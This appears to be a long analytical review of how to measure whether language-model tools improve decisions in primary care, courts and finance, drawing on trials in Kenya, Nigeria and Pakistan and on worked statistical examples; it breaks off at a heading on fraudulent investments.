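A tool used in a working clinic may write part of the record that experts later grade. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 clinics of Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. The participants were 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to receive AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that reads the record as the officer fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal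 with advice.

Experts reviewed 2,000 of the resulting records. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), the completeness of the note (1.68) and the treatment plan (1.71), and none of these differences is likely to be due to chance. But the officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* raises a related problem.

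According to that 2025 study, busy doctors often write down only their immediate next steps, and when they see a model's fuller plan, they may add steps they already intended to take. A better-rated note can therefore reflect better care, a fuller record of the same care, or copied text.

### Reviewers who read the notes and physicians who saw the patient

An earlier study in the same Kenyan clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found that clinicians using an almost identical tool made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors, but it too relied on the records to judge care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) designed their study in Kano, Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, to avoid this weakness.

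At two clinics, 21 community health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan for each one. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician then examined the same patient from scratch, provided the actual treatment, and afterwards rated the health worker's original and revised plans in random order, without being told which was which. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, Abaluck's public registration of the study, named this comparison as the main analysis. The design protected patients from bad advice, but it also meant the health workers knew nobody would carry out their plans.

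The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of 660 patients and their diagnoses for 41%. They reported that the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, but the physicians' ratings showed little improvement. Among the 450 patients with properly randomised ratings, the physicians found some error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered this by 0.9 percentage points, which is well within the range of chance. They considered the original and revised plans equally harmful for 51% of patients and were about evenly divided over which was more harmful for the rest. Missing medicines fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but useless tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

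Three academic doctors also reviewed the notes of 59 patients, with two doctors per patient. The table shows how the feedback changed the ratings of these patients' plans, in percentage points, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 (−24 to −7) | −3.6 (−13 to 6) |
| Plans risking short-term harm | −12.5 (−21 to −4) | −5.0 (−17 to 7) |
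| Plans risking long-term harm | −8.4 (−13 to −3) | −6.5 (−14 to 1) |
| Plans rated less harmful than the alternative | +25.4 (12 to 38) | −7.1 (−30 to 16) |

The two groups gave similar estimates for long-term harm and differed most when they compared the plans directly. Part of the gap may be noise, because agreement between the physicians and the reviewers was barely better than chance on short-term harm (kappas of 0.03 and 0.06) and still low on which plan was better (0.20 and 0.29).

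Prejudice against AI does not explain the gap. The physicians guessed correctly which plan the model had influenced 58% of the time, so the blinding was imperfect. But they gave better ratings to plans they believed were assisted, and adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the results. The choice of patients probably doesn't explain the gap either. Abaluck and colleagues picked the 59 patients partly because the physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful. Some of those ratings will have been too harsh by chance, which should make the revised plan look better, yet the physicians still saw little improvement.

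The academic reviewers may also have been better judges, since they had four years of postgraduate training. They reported serious errors in the on-site physicians' own care for only two patients, which is evidence against a large difference in competence but doesn't rule out a smaller one. The revised notes may also merely have read better, but the reviewers had the physician's note and all the test results, so they depended less on the health worker's account than most people who review records. Abaluck and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate harm, and it found only small reductions that could be due to chance. But GPT-5 was poor at telling plans apart, since it rated 96% of the original plans as likely to cause short-term harm.

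High blood pressure is the explanation with the most direct support. When Abaluck and colleagues read the cases, the disagreement seemed to come mainly from patients whose blood pressure was uncontrolled. The model led health workers to do more about it, and the academic reviewers gave more credit for this than the physicians did. The reviewers may have been thinking of strokes avoided years later. The physicians, who had met the patients, may have doubted that the treatment would last, or considered it less urgent than the complaint the patient came in with. The clinic's instructions to the model described high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. If the physicians shared that view, the two groups disagreed more about the value of treatment than about the facts. Researchers could test the blood pressure explanation by leaving out patients with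 high blood pressure and checking whether the gap between the two groups closes.

The study therefore shows that reading notes and seeing patients can lead to different judgments of the same plans, but not that the physicians' judgment was correct.

### Orders, prescriptions and laboratory tests

*Process of care* is what clinicians do for a patient, such as the tests they order and the drugs they prescribe. A polished note cannot inflate counts of these actions, but the counts do not show whether an order was right. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, in wrong prescriptions for malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition. These results fit poorly with the better ratings for treatment plans. However, the odds ratio for correct antibiotic use was 0.86, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.55, so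 the trial could have missed a substantial change in either direction. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 cost of running the model.

Laboratory tests can show whether an order was needed. In Nigeria, the researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. They counted eligible patients without such symptoms as negative. The figures below are the net changes in the health workers' orders after the model's feedback, for patients whose status was known.

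| | Orders for patients without the condition | Orders for patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria | −22 | −1 |
| Urinary tract infection | +13 | +1 |
| Anaemia | +23 | +1 |

The feedback prevented some needless malaria tests but added needless tests for the other two conditions, and it found almost no new cases. Before the feedback, 7.4% of decisions wrongly matched treatment to these conditions. That share fell by 0.4 percentage points, which could be chance. The only malaria case lost was due to the health worker's mistake. The feedback was to confirm a positive test before treating, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

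There were too few extra anaemia tests to show that the model picked the wrong patients. Abaluck and colleagues take the tests' low yield as a sign that it did, because 11% of those screened had anaemia. At that rate, 24 patients chosen at random would have included one case or none about a quarter of the time.

The tests also show the limits of using the on-site physicians as a reference standard. Of 49 patients with anaemia, the physicians ordered a test for only four, the same number as the health workers did before the feedback. A study that scored plans only by their agreement with the physicians would have given health workers credit for missing the other 45. However, the laboratory tests covered only three conditions, so they cannot show whether a patient with back pain or a rash was managed correctly. The study also took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon.

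Records of how clinicians used the advice help explain why it changed so little. In Nigeria, the model suggested 3.8 changes to the plan per patient. GPT-5 judged that 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have taken it further away. The health workers followed 37% of the first group and 34% of the second, so they hardly filtered the advice. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the patient, its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

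In Kenya, the experts rated the advice more favourably than the officers' responses to it. They reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which AI Consult shows when the model classifies something in the record as wrong or harmful. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response justified in only 284 cases. Because the officers followed the advice either fully or not at all in 427 cases, at least 289 of the 716 unjustified responses must have involved following it partly.

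Officers ignoring good advice could plausibly explain a weak effect on patients. But an officer who ignored an alert may have known something that was not in the record. The sample also does not include dangerous plans for which the model raised no alert.

### What happened to the patients

The main outcome of the Kenyan trial was *treatment failure* within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event, which could be anything from an inappropriate prescription or missed diagnosis to death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know each patient's group decided which events counted.

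Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officer had access to the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. The raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with the model, but after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer they were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08).

Raw and adjusted figures can show opposite effects when the groups being compared are spread unevenly across places with different risks. In the invented example below, the tool cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic.

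| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) |

The tool looks harmful in the bottom row only because more of its patients attended the clinic where failure is common. An adjusted analysis compares patients within each clinic, so it shows the benefit.

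The Kenyan trial had this kind of imbalance because it randomized officers rather than patients. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the model and 401 to the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 to the group with the model and 585 to the other. If failure was more common at clinics like Zimmerman, that alone could produce the reversal. The adjustment also accounts for differences between officers, so a few busy officers with many failures affect the result less than they do in the raw totals.

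The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison if the researchers chose the adjustments in advance. It still doesn't establish a benefit, because the interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the model, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they come from a statistical model that pulls each clinic's result towards the overall average, so they tend to agree.

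Improving patient outcomes is the ultimate aim of a health service, and good writing cannot improve them directly. But most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so a clinician who gives a useless drug for a cold will usually record a success. Fourteen days of follow-up is also too short to show the effect of finding high blood pressure or diabetes.

### Choosing a primary outcome for all of primary care

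A trial needs one *primary outcome*, chosen in advance, so that researchers cannot pick whichever result looks best. Agweyu and colleagues say that the right choice for a general-purpose tool in primary care is an open question. Deaths and hospital admissions matter most, but only 31 of their 9,347 patients had either, 14 with the model and 17 without. They cite an estimate that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. An outcome tied to one disease requires fewer patients but doesn't measure most of what the tool does.

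Combining many events into one outcome, as the Kenyan trial did, raises the number of events counted, but a second visit for the same cough then counts as much as a death. Good care can also make the result look worse. If the tool prompts officers to tell parents to bring a child back when a fever persists, more children will return with unresolved symptoms, and some of them will be safer because they came back.

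Abaluck and colleagues tried to put every kind of error on a single scale, the amount of healthy life a patient would lose under the health worker's plan, so that errors in treating a rash and a heart attack could be compared. Reference points helped the physicians use the scale. A child loses about 5 hours of healthy life from an unnecessary antibiotic, 11 weeks from untreated malaria, and 28 years from not being given the right antibiotics for septic shock.

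This measure is less precise because a few huge values dominate the average. Under the original plans, patients lost an estimated 42 days each on average. Feedback reduced this by 6 days, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 35 days to an increase of 23. The researchers had expected this problem and also counted plans with very severe losses, which fell from about 3% to 2%. That difference is about four patients, so it is more a reason for a larger study than a finding.

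For a tool that covers all of primary care, the most defensible primary outcome is probably the share of patients exposed to a serious error. A second clinician would judge this by examining a random sample of patients without knowing whose care involved the tool. Researchers should define a serious error before the study begins, including how much weight to give benefits that are years away. Every patient in the sample should also have a set of laboratory tests, regardless of what either clinician ordered, because the second clinician can miss things too. Ratings of clinical notes should be secondary outcomes, which can help explain a result.

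Researchers still have to record deaths and admissions for every patient, as a check on safety. In a trial, they can set in advance the largest increase they would tolerate and test whether the data rule it out. Agweyu and colleagues set no such limit, and they warn that finding no visible difference does not show that the two groups were equally safe.

The size of effect a trial is designed to detect should depend on what the tool costs. The Kenyan researchers planned theirs to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, or one in 200. At $0.04 per patient, avoiding one failure would take $8 in running costs, before staff time, training and maintenance. An effect far smaller than a halving could therefore be worthwhile, but the trial was too small to confirm or exclude one. In the World Bank's edition of the Nigerian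 study, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such tools are not yet a public health priority in low- and middle-income countries. That is reasonable if the same effort could go into something with proven benefits, such as more physicians, but the lack of a large effect alone does not justify it.

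## Outcome measures in law

Few legal questions have an answer that can be checked the way a laboratory test can confirm malaria. Bail is an exception. A released defendant either returns to court or does not, so researchers could run a randomised experiment on bail hearings and count missed court dates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, focused their review of AI in the courts on risk scores for such decisions, partly because the outcomes are comparatively clear. The legal correctness of an opinion or the right amount of damages is much harder to measure. Lawyers and judges use language models mainly for research and drafting, where usually nothing that happens later shows who was right.

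### Why a ruling has no agreed right answer

Competent lawyers disagree about the quality of the same work. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, asked two experienced Pakistani lawyers to compare 90 pairs of judgments. Excluding ties, they preferred the same judgment in 73% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Lawyers can also disagree about who should win, since many laws use words such as "reasonable" that leave room for judgment. If an evaluator takes one panel's majority view as the reference standard, a judge who reaches a different but defensible result counts as wrong. It is usually fairer to ask whether a ruling is one that a competent judge could reach, although this standard misses smaller differences in quality.

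Reversals by a higher court can be a misleading measure of a judge's errors because only some losers appeal. Suppose two judges each decide 1,000 cases and get 100 wrong. The first hears disputes between companies, which appeal half of the wrong rulings. The second hears evictions, where tenants without lawyers appeal one wrong ruling in twenty. If all these appeals succeed, the first judge has 50 reversals and the second has five. Appeal courts also commonly defer to the trial judge on the facts, so they may uphold a ruling they would not have made.

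A judge also has to give reasons for a ruling and follow a fair procedure. Suppose a judge pastes the case file from a contract dispute into a chatbot, which suggests that the contract is void for a reason neither side has raised. The judge adopts the argument and rules for the defendant. Even if the argument is right, the claimant never had a chance to answer it. An evaluator who scored only the result would miss this problem, and one who read only the written opinion might miss it too.

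Several measures are still usable, but each has a weakness.

| Measure | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blind grading of documents | Whether the work is clear, complete and well argued | Graders who see only the document cannot tell whether it fits the evidence, and may reward polish |
| Invented or misquoted authorities | Errors that anyone with a legal database can confirm | A real and correctly quoted precedent may still be irrelevant, and omitted precedents do not count |
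| Agreement between graders | How far a score depends on who gives it | Graders can share a mistake, and good lawyers can differ |
| Appeals and reversals | Errors that someone thought worth challenging | They depend on money, legal help and the stakes, and take years |
| Time to disposal (how long a court takes to close a case) | How long the parties wait | Hasty rulings and a preference for easy cases also shorten it |
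| Consistency across like cases | Whether the result depends on which judge hears the case | Judges who rely on the same model can all make the same mistake |

Checking cited authorities is the most objective test of legal work, because two people should agree on whether a case exists and contains the quoted words. But it measures only a small part of legal quality, and work that cites no authorities passes by default.

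### Two trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of how a language model affects people's legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, 60 students at the University of Minnesota Law School had several hours of training in using GPT-4, then each completed four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work, with or without it. The researchers timed the students to measure speed. To measure quality, they graded the work on a 4.0 scale without knowing who had used GPT-4.

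| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Client memo | −0.07 | −11.8% |

The time savings are large, but the changes in quality are small and uneven. Even the largest gain is less than the step from a B+ to an A−, which is about a third of a point on the usual American scale. On the tasks where GPT-4 helped most, students whose unaided work was weaker improved more than the others, while fast and slow students saved about the same amount of time. Without knowing their grades, the students correctly identified the tasks on which GPT-4 had improved their work most.

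In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial of newer tools with 127 upper-level law students and six tasks. The students worked with Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Vincent AI is a legal tool that uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, which means it looks up passages in legal sources and bases its answer on them. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work, and students appeared to save time, as they had with GPT-4.

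In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, productivity rose significantly in five of the six tasks. One version of the paper puts the gains at 50% to 130%, and another at about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. A productivity figure that combines quality and speed can be large even when quality hardly changes. If productivity means points earned per minute, a student in the earlier GPT-4 trial who earned 3.24 for the contract instead of 3.0, in 32.1% less time, would be 59% more productive, although the grade would be only 8% higher. That gain is within the range reported for the newer tools. The improvement in quality, rather than the productivity figures, is therefore the best evidence that the newer tools were more useful.

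Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis, but their work also contained some *hallucinations*, or made-up cases and facts. Students who used Vincent AI had about as many as students without AI, whose work also contained some. A count of hallucinations is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison group. It should also be reported separately from the overall grade, because work that cites a fictitious precedent can still get a good grade.

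Both trials graded documents that no real client acted on. In the first trial, the client memo was probably the task closest to a decision, since a client may act on it. GPT-4 saved the least time on that task, and the average grade fell slightly. Neither trial established how well students reason once they no longer have the model, which a separate trial examined in 2026.

### An experiment with 1,559 judges

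Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its district courts had 1.86 million pending cases in 2024. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge enters a question, the system runs a keyword search through about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. It adds the ten best-matching passages to the question, and the model answers with footnotes that the judge can open to check the source. The keyword search can miss a relevant precedent that is worded differently from the question.

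The 1,559 trial judges who enrolled came from 118 districts and made up about half of Pakistan's trial judiciary. One group received JudgeGPT and *targeted training*, six evening lectures on using it for research, summaries and drafting, and on checking its output. A second group received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. A third group received only the general course.

| Start | Judges | Condition |
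|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 487 | JudgeGPT and targeted training |
| September 2024 | 492 | JudgeGPT and targeted training |
| February 2025 | 218 | JudgeGPT and targeted training |
| February 2025 | 180 | JudgeGPT and general course |
| February 2025 | 182 | General course only |

According to the trial's registered analysis plan, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), the first 979 judges took part in a separate lottery that decided only whether they got JudgeGPT immediately or had to wait until September. The fairest comparison of all three conditions is therefore among the 580 judges who started in February 2025.

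Targeted training increased judges' use of AI. Forty weeks after getting access, judges with this training had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts, while those who took the general course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. Some of the difference came from the targeted training's homework, which required judges to use AI. Active accounts also fell from 692 of 1,326 registered accounts in March 2025 to 234 of 1,531 in May 2026.

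The judges without JudgeGPT could still use other chatbots, so the trial compares a tailored tool and course with whatever AI judges would have used anyway. In the follow-up survey, 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. Access to JudgeGPT with targeted training raised this share by about 13 percentage points. When Mehmood and colleagues counted only the trained judges who started in February 2025, the gain was about 8 points, with a 95% interval from −5 to 21.

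### Whether the courts closed more cases

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that training 20% of a district's judges to use JudgeGPT led to 1,848 more resolved cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. They compared districts by the share of judges who had begun in March 2024, rather than comparing the three groups. The court statistics end in December 2024, before the group without JudgeGPT had started. The result therefore cannot show whether JudgeGPT with targeted training increases output more than JudgeGPT alone.

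Chance only partly determined each district's share of judges with immediate access, because the share also depended on how many volunteered. Suppose two districts have 20 judges each, and 16 volunteer in the first but only four in the second. If the lottery gives half the volunteers immediate access, the shares are 40% and 10%, and the gap comes entirely from the number of volunteers. The researchers found no clear differences between more and less exposed districts before the trial, but a district whose judges are eager to take an evening course on AI may also be changing in other ways. Comparing districts with the same share of volunteers would remove most of this problem, because differences in access would then come only from the lottery.

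The estimated effect also looks too large for the amount of use. The researchers calculate that it implies each trained judge resolved 38.5 more cases a month, a third more than the usual 115. From March to August 2024, when nearly all the accounts belonged to the first group, judges sent about 27 prompts per account per month, including homework, so each prompt would have had to produce more than one extra resolved case. Judges who got access in September may have resolved some of the extra cases, but that would explain little of the discrepancy.

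An alternative analysis uses the number of trained judges instead of their share. It implies that doubling this number would add about 15,000 cases a year, half of an average district's total. This estimate more likely reflects some other change in the districts with many trained judges than an effect of the training. Case closures nationwide rose by 50% in 2024, from 3.3 million to almost 5 million, and large courts probably accounted for much of the increase.

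The paper's summary statistics also appear to contain an error. The share of trained judges cannot exceed 1, but its listed average is 1.68 and its maximum is 48. If those values entered the main analysis, a few districts with faulty staffing figures could have produced the result. This is less likely because the estimate remained positive when the researchers left out any one region, but that check does not explain the impossible values. The researchers also had not registered the number of cases closed as an outcome, because they obtained the court data only later. For now, the study is weak evidence that JudgeGPT increased that number.

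### What happened to quality

At the same exposure of 20%, appeals fell by about 0.17 per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of 19.4. This estimate comes from the same comparison of districts, and the fall could be chance (p = 0.08). Timing may also explain part of it. When judges close more cases, rulings increase at once but some of the appeals arrive the following year, so the appeal rate can fall at first even if the rulings are no better. Mehmood and colleagues say it may take several years before they can usefully study reversals.

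They also examined the opinions themselves. The table gives their estimates for judges who used JudgeGPT after targeted training, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Measure | Judges without JudgeGPT | Change with JudgeGPT and targeted training |
|---|---|---|
| Text that a detector classed as AI-generated | 15% | +8.5 points (0.3 to 17) |
| Length in words | 1,848 | −104 (−537 to 329) |
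| References to statutes and precedents | 7.4 | −2.9 (−8.9 to 3.1) |
| Reading difficulty, in standard deviations | 0.02 | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.08) |
| Later opinion preferred to earlier one | 42% | +17 points (0 to 34) |
| Bias against women, from 0 to 3 | 0.26 | +0.01 (−0.14 to 0.16) |
| Pro-Muslim bias, from 0 to 3 | 0.42 | −0.03 (−0.20 to 0.14) |

The researchers conclude that quality did not suffer and may have improved slightly. Their main evidence for an improvement is in the fifth row. The language model GPT-5-mini compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the course, and preferred the later one more often if the judge had used JudgeGPT after targeted training. The two Pakistani lawyers agreed with GPT-5-mini in 70.6% of comparisons, almost as often as with each other, so its grades seem to measure much the same thing as a lawyer's reading of the text. But neither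 the lawyers nor GPT-5-mini had the case file, so their comparisons could not show whether the judge had described the evidence accurately or overlooked a witness.

The sample is also small and selective. Pakistan's lower-court judgments are not systematically available in digital form, so judges submitted their own as part of the course. The main comparison of quality covers 259 judges, about one in six. Judges who had just learned to polish text with AI may have chosen their best-written judgments.

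In this small sample, being assigned JudgeGPT only weakly predicted using it, which makes the intervals in the table unreliable. The researchers also ran a joint test of both groups with JudgeGPT, which is less affected by this problem. It showed no clear effect on the quality comparison (p = 0.19) but did show one on the number of references (p = 0.037), with negative estimates for both groups. This result deserves more attention than the paper gives it, although fewer references may simply mean less padding. The count also needs checking, because an appendix reports an average of about 125 references rather than seven, and no clear change.

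Mehmood and colleagues do not report checking whether the cited cases existed or supported the judge's point, which is a serious gap. Pakistan's Supreme Court urged judges to verify AI output, citing a study in which GPT-4 hallucinated in 58% of its legal answers, according to Nukta. JudgeGPT's document search should make invented cases rarer, but only a check of the opinions could confirm that. The researchers already have about 4,000 opinions and could check a random sample of the citations with fairly little effort.

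### Asking the model to decide

The chat logs provide evidence, unavailable from the opinions, of how judges used the model. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for an explanation of law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the substance and wanted the model to write or edit the text. Mehmood and colleagues call another fifth *substantive AI delegation*, in which the judge asked the model to choose the result, supply the reasoning or write the opinion with little guidance beyond the facts. In one example, a judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked how the case should end.

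Pakistan's Supreme Court has held that AI may support research and clear writing but must never take over the judge's interpretive role, according to Courting The Law's *Judicial Use of AI in Pakistan*. By that standard, letting a model choose the result is inappropriate even if the model gets it right. The logs cannot be used to count how often this happened because they do not record whether the judge had already reached a view or followed the answer. Researchers could identify cases in which a judge had already decided and was getting a second opinion by having judges enter a provisional result before they ask the model.

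Targeted training shifted use towards improving and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions. Trained judges also more often made the decision themselves before asking the model to carry it out. The researchers give no figure for how training changed delegation. Even if a smaller share of prompts delegated decisions, the number of delegated decisions could have risen, because trained judges sent at least four times as many prompts. For example, if an untrained judge sent 50 prompts and a fifth were delegation, that would be ten requests. A trained judge who sent 200 prompts would make 40 such requests at the same share, and ten only if the share fell to a twentieth.

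### Whether faster disposal means better judging

Speed is valuable in itself in law. Pakistan's constitution promises inexpensive and expeditious justice, and a person who waits years for a ruling on a house or a pension suffers even if the ruling is right. But according to CW Pakistan, the Supreme Court has also warned that courts may sacrifice the values that underpin justice when they rush. Closing more cases is therefore a benefit to weigh alongside the quality of the rulings, but it is not evidence of that quality.

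Mehmood and colleagues argue that trained judges did not simply work harder, since they did not report spending clearly more hours on research or administration. This does not show that their rulings were as careful as before. If a judge closes a third more cases in the same hours, each case gets a quarter less time. That is harmless if the judge saves the time on formatting and grammar, but not if the judge spends less time reading the evidence. Judges can also close more cases by taking the easy ones first, which makes the parties to difficult cases wait longer.

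A blind review of complete case files would answer the question far better than appeals or writing scores. Researchers would randomly select cases handled by the judges who started in February 2025, rather than let the judges choose which opinions to submit. For each case, at least two experienced judges who did not know which group it came from would read the evidence and hearing record and reach their own result before seeing the ruling. They would then assess whether the ruling was one a competent judge could reach, whether it answered each side's main arguments, and whether every cited authority existed and supported the point.

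As in primary care, the main outcome would be the share of decisions with a serious error. The researchers would also need to know how many cases each judge closed and how long the pending ones had been open. If trained judges closed more cases without putting off the hard ones, and the data ruled out an unacceptable rise in serious errors, the faster pace would be an improvement. If serious errors rose, the judiciary would have to decide how many wrong rulings it would accept in exchange for shorter waits.

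## Outcome measures in finance

Financial decisions have clearer outcomes than legal ones. A borrower repays or defaults, and investors can check their portfolios' value every day. But these outcomes often come too late, or depend too much on luck, to show whether a language model improved someone's decisions. The difficulty differs between lending, investing and advising clients.

| Decision | Who decides | Who bears an error | Outcome, and when it appears |
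|---|---|---|---|
| Granting credit | A loan officer or credit committee | The bank if a borrower defaults, the applicant if the bank refuses a sound loan | Repayment or default, over months or years |
| Choosing investments | An investor, or a fund manager acting for investors | The investor | Gains and losses daily, but evidence of skill only after many years |
| Advising a client | The client, after hearing the adviser | Mainly the client | The client's choice at once, its effect on the client's goals often decades later |

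In credit, a lender's default rate can fall even though its decisions get worse. Suppose a loan officer approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and 40 of them default, a rate of 5%. With a model, the officer would approve only 500 of the same applicants, and 15 would default, a rate of 3%. The bank avoids 25 defaults but loses 275 borrowers who would have repaid. It gains only if a default costs more than 11 times what a repaid loan earns, and the 275 applicants are worse off either way. A real bank could not make this calculation, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

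### Why returns are a poor test

An investor's *excess return* is the return above that of a suitable benchmark, such as a market index. Let μ be its yearly average and σ its volatility, meaning the standard deviation from year to year. The ratio μ/σ is the *information ratio*. After T years, the standard error of the average is σ/√T, so the t-statistic, which measures how far the average is from zero relative to the noise, is roughly

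t = μ / (σ/√T) = information ratio × √T.

Researchers usually require a t-statistic of at least 1.96 before they call a result statistically significant. An adviser who beats the index by an average of 1.5 percentage points a year, with a volatility of 5 points, has an information ratio of 0.3. The adviser's expected t-statistic reaches 1.96 after (1.96/0.3)², or about 43 years, and even then about half of such advisers would fall short through bad luck. A study with the usual 80% chance of detecting their skill would need about 87 years. After five years, one in four of these advisers would still be behind the index.

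Measuring returns daily does not shorten the wait. A trading day has about 1/252 of the yearly excess return but 1/√252 of the yearly volatility, so the ratio of excess return to volatility is lower, which cancels out the gain from more observations. Following more investors helps only if their portfolios differ. If the excess returns of any two investors have a correlation of 0.5, following an unlimited number of investors would only cut the 43 years to about 21, which is still longer than any version of a language model is likely to stay in use.

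In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected daily stock recommendations from several language models and found no statistically significant abnormal returns. Returns are so noisy that this finding does not prove that the models lack skill. A good year for a commercial tool is equally weak evidence of skill, because among 40 tools with none, one would be expected to beat the index by a statistically significant margin through luck.

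### Measures that are available sooner

Loan officers can state a probability of default before they decide, and researchers can grade it with a proper scoring rule such as the *Brier score*. This is the average, over all loans, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for default, 0 for repayment). Lower scores are better. If 10 of 100 similar borrowers default, an officer who gave each a 10% risk scores 0.090, one who said 2% scores 0.096, and one who said 30% scores 0.130. The penalty for saying 2% is small, although a bank that believed it would charge far too little interest. Researchers should therefore also calculate what the forecasts would have cost the bank.

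Researchers can use old loan applications to avoid waiting for repayment. Jung (2025), in *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, showed 720 Egyptian loan officers past applications with randomly assigned applicant names. Officers approved the same application 6.2% more often when it had a man's name, mostly because they were generous to men with weak applications, including applications for loans that had later defaulted. The study didn't involve AI, but the same method would work with an assistant. If the bank has trained the assistant on its past loans, researchers must test it on applications left out of the training.

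For investments and advice, evaluators can judge a choice on the day the client makes it. One test is *suitability*, or whether it fits the client's stated goals and tolerance for risk. If a client needs $40,000 for a house in two years, putting all of it into shares is unsuitable even if the market then rises by 30%. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues asked 32 models to advise 64 invented investors and found the advice generally suitable. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) found that following GPT-5.2's advice would move people closer to the lifetime saving and investing recommended in economic theory, with larger savings buffers and a smaller share of stocks as they age.

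Both studies examined the model's advice rather than anyone's decisions, and advice that is suitable on average can still be wrong for some people. According to MIT Sloan, the models told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply, even when they had savings. The advice also differed between men and women. Choukhmane and colleagues attribute one-third of the difference in recommended stock holdings to the model's response to the stated gender and two-thirds to the different questions men and women asked, which an evaluation would miss if the evaluator wrote all the questions.

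Diversification is easier to check. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) reports that, in the study by Carlin and colleagues, one version of ChatGPT recommended about 20 holdings, with 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia. If Nvidia's share price halved, the investor would lose 9% to 10% of the portfolio on that stock alone. Buying a broad fund would avoid most of this risk.

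Fees are known in advance, and their effect compounds. If two funds earn the same return before fees, and one charges 1% a year and the other 0.2%, an investor in the more expensive fund has about 21% less after 30 years. An evaluator doesn't need to forecast the market to see that choosing the more expensive fund is a mistake.

The clearest mistakes are *dominated choices*, where another available option is better whatever happens. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested such a choice in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Two funds track the same invented index. Fund A takes 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B takes 6 units and 3%. After fees, a payment of 100 units is worth 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units times the index's growth in Fund A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 units times the same growth in Fund B, so Fund B is better however the index moves. For payments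 below about 67 units, Fund A is always better. Evaluators can score this choice immediately, without knowing how much risk the investor wants to take.

### Warnings about fraudulent investments

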